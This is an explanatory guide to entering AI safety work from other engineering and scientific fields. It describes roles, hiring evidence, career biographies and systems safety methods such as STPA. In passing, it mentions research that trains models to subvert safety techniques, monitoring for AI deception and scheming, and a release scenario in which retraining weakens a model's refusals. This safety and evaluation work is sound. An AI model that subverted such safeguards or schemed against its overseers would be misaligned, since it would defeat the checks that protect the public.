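# Moving into AI safety from other engineering fields, and what makes a late entry viable

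## What is AI safety work, and what does a late entry mean?

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. It includes technical research, policy, security, and running the organisations that do this work. Alignment is the part that aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. The harms people worry about range from a criminal using a model to plan an attack to a system acting against the people who operate it. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, places the worst cases among the threats to civilisation.

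AI safety is a young field. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* puts the number of people working full time on the risks of advanced AI at a few dozen in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025. Hardly anyone over 35 can have trained for it from the start, so its experienced people began in other work or study. This is partly why people in other professions, especially engineers, ask whether they could move into it and whether it is too late.

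### The kinds of work

Empirical researchers run experiments on existing AI models. *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, a job advertisement from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes a representative project in which researchers train a language model to subvert the company's safety techniques, then test how well it succeeds. This is similar to testing a beam or a valve to destruction. A safeguard that fails against a model trained to defeat it may also fail against a model that turned out badly by accident. These researchers spend most of their working day programming.

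Theoretical researchers reason mathematically about AI systems, including systems that nobody has built yet. For example, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* deals with estimating a neural network's average output, E[*f*(*x*)]. The network *f* is a chain of simple calculations governed by a great many adjustable numbers, and its inputs *x* are drawn at random from a bell curve. The usual method is to run the network on *n* such inputs and take the mean. The error shrinks only with the square root of *n*, so ten times the accuracy requires a hundred times as many runs. The Center's researchers instead calculate an estimate without running the network, and for wide networks (those with many units in each layer) their estimate is more accurate. The result covers untrained networks, and the researchers hope to extend it to trained ones. One link with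 safety is that sampling is bad at finding rare events. A behaviour that occurs on one input in a billion will almost certainly not turn up in a million tries.

Evaluators measure what a particular model can do and how it behaves. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) publishes one such measure, the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) describe in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed human experts on a set of tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. Models tend to succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so the results can be used to estimate the task length at which a given model should succeed half the time. This is the model's 50% time horizon. Task length is the time a human expert takes, so a model with a time horizon of four hours may itself finish a four-hour task in minutes. The current version, in METR's *Task-Completion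 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, uses over a hundred software tasks and also gives the length at which a model should succeed 80% of the time. Producing these measurements involves writing the tasks, finding the experts and timing them, and an engineer who has run trials in another field will recognise much of this work.

Security staff protect AI systems and their developers from theft and tampering. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and a thief who copies the file can run the model without the developer's safeguards. One task is to find out which employees and programs have access to the weights, and then reduce their number. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026), a review of published material on hiring in the field, treats security as a separate technical category.

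Policy and governance work concerns the rules governments set for AI and the rules companies set for themselves. Some of it is legal research or lobbying, and some is compliance work inside an AI company. MATS, which runs a well-known research fellowship (a paid, selective programme in which a newcomer does a project under a mentor), interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Its report describes governance work as largely explaining technical issues to non-experts in meetings, memos and briefs. An example would be a two-page memo that tells a legislator's staff what a time horizon is and what would go wrong if they wrote one into a bill.

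Generalists work in operations, management, communications or programmes rather than research. Zurek describes the routine work as managing contracts, answering the shared mailbox and making sure salaries arrive on time. For senior roles, 80,000 Hours names chief operating officers, chiefs of staff, recruiting leads and programme managers. Many generalists work in field-building, which means recruiting, training, funding or placing other people in AI safety. A typical field-building task is writing a course and teaching it online. Fewer people work as grantmakers, who decide which projects get philanthropic money. Zurek cites an estimate of 30 to 60 worldwide.

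These categories overlap in practice. The alignment team in Anthropic's advertisement runs experiments, assesses new models before release and works with outside evaluators.

### Who employs these people

AI companies separate technical safety work into two kinds of job. MATS reports that research staff try out new ideas, while implementation staff build those ideas into the product. Implementation is difficult because a change that makes a model refuse more harmful requests must not also make it worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. Companies fill implementation jobs largely with their own engineers, who already know the systems, so an outsider with some relevant expertise has a better chance at the research jobs.

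Governments now employ people in AI safety too. The UK's AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests leading models before their public release and has a budget of £66 million a year. It employs more than 100 technical staff. It also has policy, operations and strategy teams, whose members have come from the prime minister's office, the national security services, start-ups and large companies.

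Nonprofits do research, evaluation, policy work and most of the field-building. Some people prefer them for their independence from the AI companies, which is real but limited. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given the evaluators the final model, a "railfree" version of it, and access to its raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering. In return, METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication.

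Universities employ professors, who teach and supervise as well as lead research, and doctoral students. 80,000 Hours suggests that most junior posts in theoretical work are probably at universities. It also points out that a lot of relevant academic research goes by other names, such as interpretability (the study of why a model does what it does) or adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a model). Counting only people with "AI safety" in their job title therefore misses some of those who do it.

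### Leads and contributors

A research lead proposes projects, sets the direction and manages a team. A contributor carries out the research, and in empirical work is often a research engineer, who writes the code and runs the experiments. Employers have different requirements for the two roles, which matters to anyone coming from another profession.

*Research Lead* (2026), a job advertisement from the nonprofit FAR.AI, asks for someone who will develop an agenda, build a team around it and mentor the technical staff, while still writing some code. FAR.AI will judge the lead by whether AI companies and governments change what they do, and counts publications as useful but secondary. Such a job requires research taste, the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing, which people usually acquire through years of research. According to 80,000 Hours, the vast majority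 of leads have a doctorate. People can also become leads by starting as contributors, and at some large companies the boundary between the two roles has blurred.

Contributors mainly need to be able to build things. Anthropic's research engineer role requires significant experience in software, machine learning or research engineering, some experience of contributing to empirical AI research, and some familiarity with safety research. The advertisement waives formal credentials but later lists a bachelor's degree in a related field or equivalent experience. 80,000 Hours reports two rules of thumb from employers. Google DeepMind's safety team was probably interested in interviewing anyone who shared its interests and could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic would interview straight away anyone who could, in a few weeks, add a complex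 feature to a major machine learning library or fix a very serious bug in one. Both rules are some years old, and MATS now describes AI company teams moving towards software agents that build entire features by themselves, so the rules are a better guide to what employers value than to the standard applicants must meet today.

Theoretical work has its own entry requirements. In 2023 the Alignment Research Center was open to hiring people with no research background. According to 80,000 Hours, it looked for creativity, experience proving theorems or designing algorithms, broad knowledge of mathematics and computer science, and long thought about the alignment problem. A mathematician or theoretical physicist might meet most of these requirements and completely fail the software tests.

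Another role is research manager. At MATS, research managers guide and coordinate researchers but don't do the research themselves. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* says that project managers, people managers and executive coaches can do this job very well without being great researchers. It may suit someone who has run engineering teams for fifteen years better than either of the research roles.

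Seniority in another engineering field only partly carries over to AI safety. An engineer who leads a department elsewhere may have the management skills of a research lead but not the research skills, and may have to join as an individual contributor, judged on code, alongside people twenty years younger.

### Two ways of being late

A late entry can mean joining AI safety after ten or more years in another career, or joining once the field has become crowded. The first is easy to see from a CV, but the second is a matter of degree and has no agreed start date.

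A person can enter AI safety late in their own career or late in the field's growth. Suppose an engineer, Helen, moved into AI safety in 2017, at 45, after 22 years checking the safety of chemical plants. She was late in her career, with a salary to lose, perhaps a family to support, and about twenty working years left, compared with a graduate's forty. But she was early in the field, when a few dozen people worked in it, most of its questions were open, and there were very few jobs she could have applied for. Now suppose Helen was born much later and enters AI safety in 2026, at 23, straight from her chemical engineering degree. She has no career to give up, but she is late to the field because a thousand or more people have already joined it and many others her age are applying for the same positions.

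The Helen who moves at 45 in 2026 is late on both counts, but the growth that hurts the graduate might help her, because a field that has taken in many young people needs others to supervise them. The employers in the MATS interviews complained above all of a shortage of senior people who could mentor juniors. They mostly meant senior AI safety researchers, however, so Helen's prospects depend far more on whether they would count her 22 years in chemical plants as seniority, and for which posts, than on her age.

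### Who counts as an outsider, and how good the evidence is

"Outside computer science" covers the other branches of engineering, physics, mathematics and the life sciences. Lawyers, civil servants, teachers and other non-technical professionals also move into AI safety, but their experience is useful mainly as a comparison. The line between computer science and the other technical fields is a little artificial. 80,000 Hours says technical researchers need a quantitative background, though not necessarily in computer science, and that most engineering or mathematics degrees cover the calculus, linear algebra and statistics behind machine learning. Anthropic says in a job advertisement that it regards AI research as an empirical science with as much in common with physics and biology as with computer science, but it also says that all interviews for the post take place in Python, a programming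 language.

Most evidence on these moves comes from surveys, interviews and personal accounts with small samples. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) covers 38 leaders of organisations. Even if they were a random sample, a finding that half of them held some view would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs introductory courses, based *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* on about a dozen conversations, perhaps a few more. MATS describes its own report as a synthesis of impressions and "not a quantitative study", with fewer interviews on governance than on technical work.

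The samples are also not random, because people chose whether to answer. Employers who cannot fill a vacancy have more reason to talk about hiring than employers who are content. A few organisations also publish most of the reports. Zurek warns that the review relies heavily on MATS and a handful of others. Because the field is so small, two reports that agree may be based on answers from the same managers.

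The most serious gap is in what we know about people who tried and gave up, since few of them write about it and hardly anyone looks for them. 80,000 Hours reports that some exceptionally able people have switched to AI safety from other quantitative subjects, some within a year. There is no reason to doubt this, but the guide does not give the number who tried. If ten people switched, the odds for the next one depend on whether twelve had tried or a thousand.

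## Who has entered AI safety from outside computer science?

Nobody seems to have counted people in AI safety by original discipline, so the number who have switched from outside computer science is unknown. Training programmes publish their participants' ages and degree levels but rarely their degree subjects, and a PhD "in a technical field" could be in machine learning or hydrology. The available evidence is a few figures on age and education, plus the biographies that some organisations post of their staff and fellows.

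### Ages and degrees

Most people who enter through the research programmes are young. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, said the median fellow was 27 in a January 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. The youngest fellows are 18, because MATS can't take minors, and Kidd thought the oldest in the latest group was 55 or 60. About 20% had no bachelor's degree, usually because they were still studying for one, and about 15% had a PhD. Kidd gave rounded figures and didn't say which years they covered. The Future of Life Institute released the same interview a month later as *Can AI Do Our Alignment Homework?* (2026).

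MATS's written reports are older but more precise. In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report that almost half of that winter's 63 fellows were students. About 10% of the fellows already had a PhD and another 18% were working on one. In 2024 MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46%) replied. They were more highly qualified, presumably in part because some had finished their studies since leaving. 20% had a PhD and 40% had a master's as their highest degree.

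The share of applicants at doctoral level may also have risen. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* puts it at 20% in the sixth programme and 28% in the ninth. However, the accompanying summary describes the opposite trend, and the percentages for the tenth programme add up to only 75, so the trend is unreliable until someone checks the data.

ARENA, a five-week programme in London that teaches the machine learning used in safety research, had 29 participants in January and February 2026. The vast majority were between their mid-twenties and early thirties, a narrower range than in the previous round. Seven had worked as software engineers for at least a year, and seven had or were pursuing a PhD in a technical field. The organisers selected partly for programming ability, using a coding test, so an engineer who couldn't program would have struggled to get in, whatever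 else they knew. ARENA describes a large proportion of the group as mid-career software engineers. Given the participants' ages, "mid-career" here means about thirty, so the description isn't evidence that engineers in their late forties took part.

Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed about 125 alignment researchers for *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, the largest of these samples from outside the training programmes. They found nearly all their respondents by posting on LessWrong, an internet forum where people have long discussed AI risk, and offered to give $40 to charity for each eligible reply. Most respondents were under 30. More than 55% agreed that alignment should be a more multidisciplinary field. Men and women tended to differ on whether alignment research requires an engineering-style background.

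All of these samples probably make the field look younger than it is. MATS and ARENA train newcomers, and only about 40% of the people in the forum survey had been involved for two years or more. A former civil servant who joined a government institute at 50 would not appear in any of these samples. Still, a newcomer would compete for research posts with the people in these programmes, most of whom are under 35.

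Kidd says that employers badly want experience, and that fellows who arrive with a research background do much better on average than those without one. But Kidd adds that the most useful AI tools are very new, so a 23-year-old who uses them all day may well be better with them than someone whose employer hasn't adopted them yet. Still, an experienced researcher can learn a coding tool in a few weeks, while research experience takes years to build.

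### Previous fields

MATS (2026) tells prospective applicants that many successful fellows come from mathematics, physics, policy research and security studies, and that machine learning experience helps but isn't essential. It doesn't give numbers, so the best alternative is to count fellows' backgrounds in published biographies.

ERA, another fellowship programme, has separate groups for technical research and governance. Of the nine technical fellows in ERA's *Our Winter 2026 Fellows*, four came from outside computing and mathematics: two from physics, one from medicine and neuroscience, and one from psychology. The seven in ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* came mostly from computing, machine learning and mathematics, and none mentions a background in natural science or medicine. The combined share from outside computing and mathematics was a quarter, but each cohort is too small to show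 how open the field is.

MATS listed 28 research managers in late 2026. According to their own biographies, about a dozen had a degree or a research career in physics, neuroscience, pharmaceutical science or an engineering subject other than computing. The engineering degrees were in mechanical, structural and electrical engineering, and another person had studied materials science. Other research managers had been a lawyer, a diplomat and a data analyst for a baseball team.

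The MATS group is much more varied than ARENA's, and several of its members had worked elsewhere for ten years or more. But they manage research, so a structural engineer who wants to run experiments on language models can't infer much from MATS hiring another structural engineer to coach researchers.

### Scientists and engineers who could already program

Perusha, a research manager at MATS in London, has bachelor's and master's degrees in mechanical engineering, but she also has 18 years' experience as a senior software developer and a PhD in deep reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The PhD led her to an interest in how neural networks work internally, and she then took an online alignment course and joined AI Safety Camp, a programme in which volunteers do research projects in teams. By then she had most of the technical skills,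 but she needed to learn the field's arguments, its organisations, and which problems people thought were worth working on. Her case is therefore much more informative about software developers entering the field than about mechanical engineers.

Her colleague Rich finished a master's in mathematical and theoretical physics at Oxford in 2017, concentrating on plasma physics and nuclear fusion, and then started a physics PhD at Imperial College. Four months in, he read about AI safety on 80,000 Hours' website. He left the PhD in early 2018 to become a software engineer, and spent six years learning to build software before taking an alignment course in 2024. In 2025 he did a short training programme in machine learning, then became a MATS fellow and worked on black-box monitoring, which means looking for signs of bad behaviour in what an AI system does without examining its internals. MATS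 later hired him.

Juan, a research manager in Berkeley, is the closest of these cases to an engineer from a traditional branch. He has a master's degree in structural engineering and spent five years designing buildings to withstand high winds and earthquakes. He then moved on to leading AI and data programmes for public bodies, including one that built a system to predict where road crashes would happen. He turned to AI safety after hearing Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, speak at a Nobel event in 2024, and did research for HumaneBench, a test of whether AI models support human flourishing. His years of running AI projects are a more obvious connection to AI safety than any similarity between designing for earthquakes and preparing for rare AI disasters.

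Kyungeun Lim is a better example of the value of scientific training. She has a PhD in physics from Columbia, did postdoctoral research at Yale and co-wrote more than 25 papers on dark matter and neutrino experiments. After some years as a data scientist in industry, she became an ERA fellow in 2026, working on interpretability and machine unlearning. Unlearning means removing particular knowledge, such as how to make a dangerous virus, from a model that has already learned it. The difficult part is checking that it worked, because a model that stops answering questions about the virus may still have the knowledge and produce it when someone phrases the question differently.

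Particle physicists face a similar problem when a dark matter detector records nothing. There may be nothing to record, or the detector may not be sensitive enough, so physicists put a lot of work into establishing what their equipment would have picked up. Many programmers don't have this skill. Lim says she wants to use the methods of experimental physics to build more rigorous evaluations. She also spent several years learning machine learning and data science at companies before she got a place in AI safety.

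Iftekhar, who runs the computing infrastructure for MATS fellows, trained as a physician. He did four years of heart disease research at Johns Hopkins, mainly epidemiology and statistics, then worked on AI models that combine images and text, and as a robotics engineer. It was presumably this later work that qualified him to manage clusters of processors.

### People with less computing behind them

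Fred, a research manager in London, is the best example of someone whose biography mentions no software career. He studied materials science at Oxford from 2010 to 2014, where he did research on silicon wafers, and then worked as an actuary for ten years. If he went to university at 18, he is now about 34. As an actuary he built statistical models of risk, explained technical results to busy executives and expanded a team that valued billions of pounds of insurance liabilities every month. The first two are close to a research manager's work, which includes helping fellows work out what an unclear result means and how to explain it. He lists no AI safety course or fellowship, and it isn't clear how long he took to learn the context.

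Jeffrey worked towards fusion power before he joined MATS, with a background in plasma physics, turbulence and chaos theory. He entered AI safety through policy research, studying how earlier technologies developed and how societies reacted to them, to help shape AI policy. A physicist has some advantage here, because much writing on technology policy is by people who have never worked on a technology. But the research uses historians' methods, which a PhD in plasma physics doesn't teach.

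Kidd has a physics PhD from the University of Queensland but almost didn't finish it, according to BlueDot Stories' *Why AI Safety Needs Founders*. During the PhD, Kidd discovered effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good with one's time and money. Kidd then did independent alignment research for the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative before moving to MATS, and has led strategy there since about mid-2022. MATS has roughly doubled in size each year. Kidd's physics background will have helped in judging researchers and understanding what they need, but Kidd presumably learned to raise money, hire and manage a growing staff on the job.

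None of these three became a technical researcher by relying on knowledge of their old subject instead of programming. Neither did Jim Chapman, who leads MATS's operations team after a career in senior management. Two of ERA's fellows come closer. Marek Kowalski is a doctor who was practising internal medicine at UCLA until shortly before the fellowship. He also has a PhD in computational neuroscience, for which he studied what happens in the brain when ketamine alters consciousness. At ERA he has been looking for ways to detect self-awareness in AI models. Scott Blain has a PhD in psychology and designs tests of how language models handle social situations, including whether they show early signs of deception. His previous subjects include theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, and apophenia, the tendency to see patterns that aren't there.

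Blain's expertise transfers more directly than anyone else's here. Psychologists have spent decades learning how to write a test question that measures one ability and not another, and how people pass a test without having the ability. Someone testing a language model for deception has to worry about both. The assumption that the test-taker is human doesn't transfer. A model may have been trained on the standard psychological tests and give the right answers from memory. Kowalski has a similar difficulty, since a language model can imitate the behaviour that doctors use to judge whether a patient is aware.

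Neuroscientists who turn to interpretability may have the most natural switch. Jinghua, a MATS research manager who did research on speech perception, sees strong parallels between working out how brains represent information and working out how neural networks do. Neural networks are easier to study in one respect, because a researcher can read every value inside them exactly, change one and run the same input again, which nobody can do with a brain. So a neuroscientist's questions, such as what a group of cells responds to, carry over better than the laboratory techniques do. Neuroscientists still have to learn the software used to investigate those questions in neural networks.

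Kowalski and Blain were still fellows when ERA published their biographies. Their cases show that a programme will admit a doctor or a psychologist to do technical work, but not whether employers will then hire them.

### How much an outside record counts

MATS has put numbers on the value of research experience from another field. In the summer of 2026 it had 2,210 completed applications, and it ranked people on its empirical track with a formula:

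total = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution was weighted 50% machine learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. MATS then multiplied the research score by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the research they had applied to do, 0.85 if it was adjacent, and 0.60 if it was distant.

Suppose scores run from 0 to 100 and three applicants each get 80 for research skills. The first has worked on language models and receives 40 points towards the total. The second comes from an adjacent field and receives 34. The third comes from fluid mechanics, which MATS regards as distant, and receives 24. That leaves the third applicant 16 points behind the first, and a perfect score for soft skills adds only 15.

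The formula also gives mathematics only 7% of the total, against 28% for the two kinds of engineering. A physicist who is brilliant at mathematics and mediocre at programming would gain more from six months of programming than from any amount of extra mathematics. The formula applied only to the empirical track, and it only decided who reached the next stage, where mentors made their own choices. Even so, the weighting fits the biographies. Good research in another field counts for a lot, though not in full, and most of the people who got technical work had made up the difference with software skills.

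### Founders and programmes for other disciplines

People can also start their own organisation, which avoids the need for an employer to accept their background. MATS says that about 10% of its alumni have co-founded an organisation or research team, and that there are more than 30 of these, including the research groups Timaeus and Simplex. It doesn't say what the founders had studied, so the figure doesn't show whether founding is a good route for outsiders. MATS itself is a better example. Its chief executive has a physics PhD, and its chief operating officer studied particle physics and did research at CERN. Its interim scientific director, Nate, is a neuroscientist who had worked on language and schizophrenia, and had also been a data scientist at rare-disease start-ups, before moving to AI safety.

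Principles of Intelligence, formerly PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems), exists largely for people from other disciplines. It runs a fellowship for researchers who study intelligent behaviour in other settings, such as brains, ecosystems or economies, and want to apply what they know to AI. Kidd lists it among good alternatives to MATS. ARENA teaches capable people a standard set of machine learning skills, whereas Principles of Intelligence mainly values the knowledge fellows bring from their own fields. An ecologist, for example, might know something about how competing populations reach a stable balance that nobody working on systems of many AI agents has thought of.

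The best available test of whether this works would be the proportion of its fellows who go on to do AI safety research. MATS's overall success rate can't be used instead, because so many of MATS's fellows were already in computing.

### From cases to odds

The cases above show that people can enter AI safety work from physics, medicine, neuroscience, psychology, structural engineering and insurance. Another group is engineers who apply their own profession's methods, as Simon Mylius has done with hazard analysis. Because everyone described here got in, these cases can't be used to estimate a particular engineer's chance of success. A complete count of fellows by discipline would have the same limitation.

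A quarter of the fellows in ERA's two technical groups combined came from outside computing. If outsiders were also a quarter of the applicants, they were as likely as insiders to get a place, but if they were three quarters of the applicants, they were only one ninth as likely. The fellows' biographies would look the same in both cases. Only the rejected applications could distinguish them, and programmes don't publish those by discipline.

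The figures on what fellows do afterwards have a similar problem. Kidd says that about 80% of MATS's 446 past fellows went on to permanent jobs in AI safety, counting independent researchers who live on grants. But these fellows had already passed a selection process that rejected more than 90% of applicants. MATS also surveyed its alumni in 2025 and received 123 replies. Its analyst warns that engaged and successful alumni were much more likely to answer, and recommends treating the results as an upper bound.

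Low pay may exclude people even earlier, before they apply. To help set its pay, MATS asked past fellows how little they would have accepted, and 35% said they would have come for nothing. Rocket and colleagues point out that the survey could not include anyone who had stayed away because the pay was too low. MATS cut the rate from $40 an hour to $30, which paid for about 18 more places, and later heard of one person who would have applied if the pay had been higher.

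## What can safety engineers from aviation, nuclear power and similar industries contribute?

Most outsiders who do technical work in AI safety learned to program first. Safety engineers could be an exception, since preventing serious harm from complicated technology is already their job. People disagree about whether their methods work on AI, and the answer depends a good deal on the method.

### Safety belongs to the whole system

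Systems safety engineers keep aircraft, reactors and other hazardous systems safe by analysing how their parts, operators and institutions interact. Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist at MIT and the field's best-known theorist, argues that safety is a property of a whole system and not of its components. For example, an engineer can test a valve and find it reliable, but whether it is safe to leave open depends on what the pipe contains and what the operator thinks it contains.

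The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose engines shut down 40 metres above the surface even though the legs, software and engines all worked as specified. The software was supposed to shut down the descent engines at touchdown, which it detected using sensors in the legs. The legs also produced a false signal as they unfolded. This was normal for them, but nobody had put it in the software requirements, so the software registered a landing and cut the engines.

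Traditional safety analysis divides a system into parts, estimates how often each part fails and combines the results. If two independent pumps each have a 1% chance of failing in a year, the chance that both will fail is 0.01%. Leveson and Thomas accept that this works for older electromechanical equipment. It works much less well when the parts affect one another, or when they are people or software, which don't wear out at a steady rate as bearings do. The manufacturer of one aircraft's lithium-ion batteries calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

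Leveson instead treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, such as a pilot, a program or a regulator, acts on some process and receives feedback about the result. At one Austrian university, pilots kept breaking the pedals of a flight simulator, although the same pedals survived in real aircraft. The simulator didn't reproduce the small dip of the nose when an aircraft stops, so the pilots went on pressing. Adding this feedback would remove the cause of the breakages, which stronger pedals would have left in place.

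The system also includes managers and governments, and an engineer who inspected only the aircraft would miss problems there. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of a Boeing case lists three such problems: a culture of concealment, conflicts of interest between Boeing and the authorities, and Boeing's influence over its own oversight.

### Failure mode analysis and safety cases

Failure mode analysis is one of the traditional methods. Engineers list what each part of a system has to do, how it could go wrong, and the causes and effects. They then score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for likelihood and for how hard it would be to detect, and multiply the scores:

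risk priority number = severity × likelihood × difficulty of detection

A pharmacy chatbot that sometimes states the wrong dose might score 9 for severity, 2 for likelihood and 8 for difficulty of detection, which multiply to 144. Slow loading might score 2 × 6 × 1 = 12, so the team works on the doses first. Multiplying the scores can mislead, though, because a very unlikely catastrophe that is fairly easy to detect might score 10 × 1 × 3 = 30, below a common nuisance at 4 × 8 × 1 = 32.

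A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the idea in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims supporting it, and evidence supporting those. In *Safety Case Engineer*, a job advertisement from the UK's fusion energy authority (UKAEA), the engineer influences the design of high-hazard facilities and writes and maintains their safety cases. The aim is to show that the risks are as low as reasonably practicable, meaning that reducing them further would cost grossly more than the improvement is worth.

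Feakins and colleagues want safety cases to influence design, and they complain that most AI safety cases start with a finished model and argue that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and firing birds into it is only one of the checks. The equivalent for AI would include decisions about training, such as whether to remove material on dangerous pathogens from the data. The criticism is fair, but the comparison has a limit. Engineers can calculate how a turbine blade will behave from the shape they choose, whereas AI developers have to train a model and then find out what the training produced. The safety argument for a model will therefore have to rely more on testing than the argument for an engine does.

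### An STPA analysis of a model release

STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a four-step method for finding hazards by examining how each control action in a system could become unsafe. For example, analysts at an AI company could use it to study how a committee's decision about when to release a new model to the public could lead to disaster.

They start with losses, which are outcomes that the people affected would find unacceptable. Two are enough here:

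- L-1: People are killed or injured.
- L-2: Criminals steal or destroy other people's data.

Next they identify the hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. A hazard has to be something the company can control. "A terrorist wants to make a virus" doesn't qualify. It also has to be something the company never wants, so "the public can use the model" doesn't qualify either, just as an airline doesn't count "aircraft in flight" as a hazard. These two do:

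- H-1: The public can use a model that gives substantial help with making a biological weapon (leads to L-1).
- H-2: The public can use a model that breaks into computer systems on request (leads to L-2).

The analysts reverse each hazard to get a safety constraint, for example that the public must not have access to a model that gives such help. They add a second constraint that if people do get access, the company must detect this and cut them off.

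In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what and what information each controller gets back. The chief executive sets the committee's targets. The committee can approve a release, restrict access or withdraw the model, and a deployment team carries out its decisions. Before a release, the evaluators send the committee test results, and afterwards the staff who monitor how people use the model send it reports.

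The third step takes each control action and looks for the circumstances in which it would be unsafe. There are four ways this can happen:

| How the action becomes unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when the situation requires it | The committee leaves the model available after users find a reliable way round its safeguards. |
| Someone takes it when it is dangerous | The committee approves a model whose safeguards an amateur can get round. |
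| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The committee approves the model before the evaluators have finished testing it. |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The committee limits the model to vetted customers, then lifts the limit before anyone has checked the repair. |

The last row applies only to actions that continue over time, such as a restriction. An approval happens at a single moment.

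The fourth step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe action might occur. In one scenario, the evaluators test the model on Monday and find that it refuses every request for help with dangerous viruses. On Wednesday, engineers retrain it slightly because customers complained that it won't answer harmless biology questions. The retraining fixes this but also weakens the refusals that the evaluators tested. On Friday, the committee reads Monday's results and approves the release. A few months later, somebody uses the model to make a pathogen.

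Someone looking for a failed component would have trouble finding one, because the evaluators measured correctly, the engineers did what customers wanted and the committee followed its rules. But the committee mistakenly believed that the results described the model it was releasing. The analysts can now write a requirement that every test result identify the exact version tested and that any later change to the model cancel the approval.

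In a second type of scenario, the decision is safe but is not carried out properly. For example, the committee might order a model withdrawn, and the deployment team might remove it from the company's website while a cloud provider keeps selling access for three days.

Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found, and many more, at lower cost. But they are among the method's main advocates, and their handbook deliberately leaves out most references, so readers can't use it to check the comparisons.

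### Simon Mylius and Heidy Khlaaf

Simon Mylius, a chartered engineer, is the clearest example of someone bringing these methods into AI safety from another branch of engineering. In a short Future of Life Institute profile, *Simon Mylius*, he says he spent 13 years working on safety-critical systems for hydrogen and high-voltage vehicles. He led systems engineering teams for more than ten years, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Simon Mylius*.

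Mylius took BlueDot Impact's alignment course in 2024. His four-week project there, *Root Cause Analysis of AI Safety Incidents*, was a runner-up for a strategy prize. About a year later he was a winter fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where he applied STPA, a hazard analysis method, to the most advanced AI systems. A paper he co-wrote in 2025 found that the method can identify causes of harm that unstructured analysis may miss.

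During the fellowship he also built a tool that uses a language model to sort reports of AI incidents by type of risk and severity (Mylius, *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, 2025). The reports come from a public database that mixes incidents involving self-driving cars with ones involving chatbots, and he told TIME that the lack of structure makes trends very hard to see. The tool became the AI Incident Tracker at MIT, which has classified 1,600 incidents (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *How is AI harming us?*). People report incidents voluntarily, so the tracker can't show how common each kind of harm is. According to the same page, nobody had yet systematically checked the classifications. In June 2026 the team published a pilot study comparing eight language models with two expert reviewers (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*, 2026).

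Learning from incidents is routine in aviation, so the idea would be familiar to an engineer. Mylius applied it to AI and built something other people could use. He was also technical lead of the Loss of Control Observatory, which searches public sources for early signs of AI systems scheming. The UK's AI Security Institute paid for that project, so at least one government body has funded work by an engineer with his background.

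Heidy Khlaaf had an easier starting point because her doctorate is in computer science. She studied formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. She then led safety audits of software in systems from drones to large nuclear power plants, according to the AI Now Institute, the policy research nonprofit where she is chief AI scientist. She was a senior systems safety engineer at OpenAI from late 2020 to mid-2021, according to the introduction to AI Now's *How AI safety took a backseat to military money*. There she led the safety evaluation of Codex, a tool that writes computer code, and developed a framework for comparing a model's performance with an assessment of the risks. Her AI Now biography describes this as the de facto method across AI labs, which may overstate its use. Later, at the security company Trail of Bits, she led cybersecurity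 evaluations for the launch of the UK institute.

Khlaaf has become a severe critic of AI companies. According to AI Now Institute's list of press coverage, The New York Times reported in September 2026 her view that these companies often ignore established safety protocols from other industries. On the podcast *Computer Says Kill*, she says the industry is reducing safety engineering to benchmarks that show very little. She also considers claims about human extinction unsubstantiated. A safety engineer can therefore do influential work on AI without sharing the worry that brought many AI safety researchers into the field.

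### What machine learning practitioners thought

For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people at six companies about what they thought of failure mode analysis and STPA. The interviewees managed, assessed or researched the social and ethical risks of machine learning, such as products that treat some groups unfairly. The interviews took place between June and August 2022 and lasted about an hour each. The interviewer spent about five minutes explaining each method, using a car tyre as the example for failure mode analysis and a new surgical technique for STPA. A ten-minute discussion followed each explanation. The interviewer alternated the order between interviews so that neither method always had the advantage of coming first.

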